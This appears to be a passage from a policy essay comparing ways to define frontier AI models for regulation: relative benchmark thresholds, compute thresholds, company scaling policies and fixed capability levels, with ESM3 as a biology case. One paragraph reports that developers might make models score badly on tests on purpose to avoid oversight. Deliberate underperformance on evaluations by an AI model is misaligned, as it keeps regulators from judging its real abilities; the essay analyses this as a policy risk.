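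The proposal also calls for new tests, reference models and thresholds every six months. A benchmark would be dropped once the three best models scored within one point of its maximum. Higher thresholds could remove older models from the class, which Hobbhahn and colleagues accept as a consequence of defining it by the most advanced models.

### Three readings of "most advanced"

The three models in the invented matrix show why a regulator has to define the comparison precisely. Suppose two new models, D and E, appear.

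| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 65 | 78 | 68 | 70.3 |
| Model C | 70 | 66 | 74 | 70.0 |
| Envelope of A, B and C | 80 | 78 | 74 | 77.3 |
| Model D | 60 | 81 | 62 | 67.7 |
| Model E | 75 | 74 | 73 | 74.0 |

D beats the envelope on task 2 but has a lower average than any of the earlier models. E has the highest average but sets no record. "Matching the most advanced models" could mean at least three things:

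| Reading | What a model must do | Covers D? | Covers E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Match B, the best single model, on average | no | yes |
| Any record | Match the envelope on at least one task | yes | no |
| Every record | Match the envelope on all three tasks | no | no |

The every-record reading doesn't work as a legal threshold. Like E, models A, B and C fall outside it, so no model would count as most advanced until one held every record. Comparing E with one earlier model at a time doesn't help, because A scores higher than E on task 1, B on task 2 and C on task 3.

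Under the any-record reading, the number of covered models depends heavily on the number of tests. In the one-factor calculation with five equally strong models, a sixth model of the same strength has an 84% chance of setting at least one record on ten tests. If the correlation between tasks is 0.8 and general ability rises by one standard deviation a year, a model half a year behind the leaders has about a 30% chance with ten tests and about a 65% chance with thirty. A regulator who adds obscure tests to catch unusual dangers would therefore also cover many ordinary models.

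Using the average avoids this problem, but the ranking then depends on how the regulator weights the tests. If task 2 counted for 70% of the average, D would come first with 75.0, ahead of B with 74.6 and E with 74.0. Even with equal weights, a set of three coding tests and one biology test gives coding three times as much influence as biology.

A new release can also change whether an older model qualifies, even though the older model itself hasn't changed. D beats B's only record, so B would no longer qualify under the any-record reading. E raises the highest average to 74.0, so B would no longer qualify under the average reading either.

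A lower bar removes some of these problems. If the reference model averaged 65, all five models would qualify, and the third of a point between A and B wouldn't matter. The leading real models can be just as hard to separate, as the top four on Epoch AI's index were in August 2026. The Commission's wording fits a lower bar fairly well, because the test is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced. But its guidelines don't include a method for weighing a record score on one task against weak scores on others.

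For models above $10^{25}$ operations, the presumption settles many of these cases in practice. D's provider could point to D's low average, and E's provider to E's lack of records, but each would have to persuade the Commission that the presumption was wrong. The ambiguity matters more below the threshold, where there is no presumption.

### ESM3, a specialist below the threshold

ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale built for protein design, is a real example of a model like D. It works with a protein's sequence of amino acids, its three-dimensional structure and its function. A user supplies part of this information, and the model predicts the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 like the leading language models, because it could lower the barriers to biological weapons. They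 conclude that the Act currently doesn't do so in any meaningful way.

The main obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a systemic-risk model is that the class includes only general-purpose models, a condition that applies before any comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, which are not among those outputs. The guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models also include models of physical systems that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

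Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 performs many tasks within biology, and that the Act doesn't define how much generality is enough. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that are general but don't meet the usual criterion. When the Commission designates a model, the types of input and output it can consider also include biological sequences. The Commission could therefore try to designate ESM3, but calling a model general-purpose when it works only with proteins would stretch the term considerably.

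Compute is another obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of $1.07\times10^{24}$ operations for the smallest version, which anyone can download. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units of data a model processes. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives

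$$6\times(1.4\times10^{9})\times(7.71\times10^{11})\approx6.5\times10^{21}.$$

The model would have to go through that data about 15 times to reach even $10^{23}$ operations. So the version that is easiest to misuse is probably also the furthest below every threshold.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, $10^{23}$ operations rather than the $10^{26}$ for general models, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The lower threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 model but probably not the downloadable one. President Trump later revoked the order.

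ESM3's danger is less clear. Qureshi and colleagues estimate from the model's documentation, without experiments, that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They also cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. Even if a model leads its field with a record in protein design, it may not remove an obstacle to an attack.

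Qureshi and colleagues also propose dropping or widening the language criterion in the guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, or using other laws such as export controls. Amending the Act would be the cleanest solution because it would let the Commission consider the danger directly, but it would take the longest. Changing only the language criterion would solve half of the problem, because ESM3 would count as general-purpose but would still be far from the most advanced models under the average reading.

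### Fixed compute thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The law's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

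A compute threshold has big practical advantages. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, doesn't need information about its rivals, and can't lower its compute figure by doing badly on a test. The threshold also doesn't depend on which model leads on which task.

The drawback is that compute is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to danger. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations can be matched two years later with $1.1\times10^{25}$, which is below the Californian threshold and just above the European one. After another year, matching it takes $3.7\times10^{24}$ operations, which is below both thresholds. Distillation can make this happen sooner, so New York's decision to drop distilled models opened a gap in coverage.

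A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. No model had reached $10^{26}$ operations when the Biden administration first used that threshold in 2023, but Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado argues that many of their developers would have to pay for audits and reports even though their models posed no catastrophic risk.

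A draft of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, offered a compromise. It covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a $10^{26}$ model would have in 2024. Because the second test was fixed to the 2024 frontier, it would cover models trained with less compute as training methods improved, and no rival's release could exempt an older model. But the set of covered models would keep growing, because ordinary models would eventually pass the 2024 level too.

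### Relative triggers in company policies

Companies also compare new models with earlier ones when they decide what to test. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this standard if its improvement was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also met the standard if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated.

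Whether a model reaches the fourfold trigger depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a company fully tests one model, then releases three more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If the company compares each release with its immediate predecessor, none reaches the trigger, although the third has 27 times the effective compute of the tested model. If it compares each release with the last fully tested model, the second has nine times the effective compute and triggers an assessment.

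The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can easily use another. But if every large developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

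The comparison must also be with a model that can do the same harmful task. A rival's record score on one step of a biological project isn't a good reason to relax safeguards on a model that can complete most of the steps.

### A moving bar

The main argument for a relative threshold is that it keeps pace with the technology and covers only a few models at a time. This matters because close testing is expensive and few people can do it well. Evaluators also have the least experience with models that go beyond all earlier ones, so these models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a fixed list of dangers would miss.

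A relative threshold can also stop covering a model soon after its release. If a regulator kept the threshold seven points below the top score on Epoch AI's index, a model that was the best in the world at release would fall below it after about six months at the recent pace of progress, even though its ability to plan an attack would not have changed.

Supporters can reply that an older model adds little danger once a better one is available. This argument holds only if the same people can use the better model for the same purpose. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models and put safeguards on the others, so an older model that anyone can download may still be the most useful one for an attacker. Its developer can't recall the downloaded copies. Defences may improve in the meantime, especially in software, where programmers can fix the flaws that a model finds, but immunity to a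 disease or a stock of vaccines takes much longer to build.

The EU's rule limits this problem because the arrival of a more capable model doesn't automatically remove older ones from the class. A model above $10^{25}$ operations stays in the class unless the Commission accepts its provider's arguments for removing it. If the Commission designated the model under its separate power, the provider must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment and must give new reasons. But if the Commission later raises the compute threshold to keep the class small, it could remove many models at once. It would be safer to apply a higher threshold only to new models and review the older ones individually.

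Relative thresholds also depend on information about rivals. A developer can't easily tell whether its model matches the most advanced ones if competitors publish scores on different tests or keep their best models private. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that companies never release. If unreleased models also counted in setting the threshold, only their developers would know where it was. If they didn't count, the threshold could be based on models months behind the most capable ones.

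Regulators have some of the same difficulty. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agency got access to Mythos 5 only after negotiations with Anthropic. In November, signatories of an open letter to EU leaders pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such checks are useful under any threshold, but under a relative one they must cover several companies at once, because one false score can change the threshold for all of them.

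Developers may also try to score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers who do this to lose customers, since they use the same benchmarks to advertise their models' strengths. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also let the regulator rerun the tests and use its own result if it was much higher. Losing customers is less of a deterrent in biology or cyber offence, because few customers choose a model for its ability to do harm.

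### Fixed capability levels and combined rules

Regulators could instead set an absolute level of capability for each kind of danger. Suppose task 2 in the table measures a dangerous ability and the level is 75. B (78) and D (81) would be covered, and E (74) would not. B would still be covered after D and E were released, however tasks 1 and 3 were weighted. ESM3 could be covered if it gave enough help with a dangerous biological task, even if it couldn't write a sentence.

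Choosing the level is difficult. A level based on the virology test that Claude Opus 5 did so well on would have been too low, since the model still couldn't replace leading specialists. Realistic trials give better evidence, but they are expensive, and a developer can't run them before the model exists. Absolute levels also cover only dangers that someone has already identified.

Rules for large developers avoid some of these measurement problems. A company's revenue is easy to check, and a rule about its general practices can cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. Large companies can also better afford the testing. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a small laboratory could build a dangerous biological model for far less than $500 million. SB 53 applies its strictest rules only when both revenue and compute are high, so they would not cover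 that model, which would fall below both thresholds.

It is more useful to apply these yardsticks to different decisions than to choose between them. A compute threshold, set lower for biological models, can identify in advance which developers should notify a regulator. A comparison with earlier models can then show which new models need the most thorough tests. It makes sense to include E in that group because of its average and, if task 2 is relevant to a serious danger, D because of its record. Including a model by mistake takes up some testing time.

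Safeguards should depend on the absolute level of danger that the tests find. If D turned out to be harmless despite its record, it would need no special restrictions. If B was dangerous when it was released, it should keep its safeguards after D and E overtake it, until new tests show that the safeguards are no longer necessary or better defences make them so.
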